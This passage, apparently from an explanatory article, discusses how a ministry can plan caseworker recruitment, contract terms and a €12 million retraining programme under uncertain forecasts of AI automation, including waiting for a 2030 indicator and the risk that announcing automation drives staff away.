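The ministry should keep recruiting and buy the right to end the contract, whichever end of the range is correct. Only the retraining decision depends on a better estimate. Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish investments that are useful on any timeline from policies that make sense only on some. The rule considers only average costs, and a ministry might reasonably pay more to avoid a year in which nobody can process claims.

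The ministry's announcements can also affect the outcome. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts can help bring about what they predict, as when chip makers planned around Moore's law. If a ministry announces that it expects to automate casework, young caseworkers may leave and job applicants may look elsewhere, leaving it with fewer staff before any software arrives.

The ministry could wait for the 2030 indicator before deciding on the retraining programme. If an agency has settled half its cases with software by then, the forecaster's probability rises from 12% to 41%, well above the 15% threshold. If no agency has, the probability falls to 7% and the ministry can keep its €12 million. Waiting makes sense as long as caseworkers who start retraining in 2031 can still finish in time.
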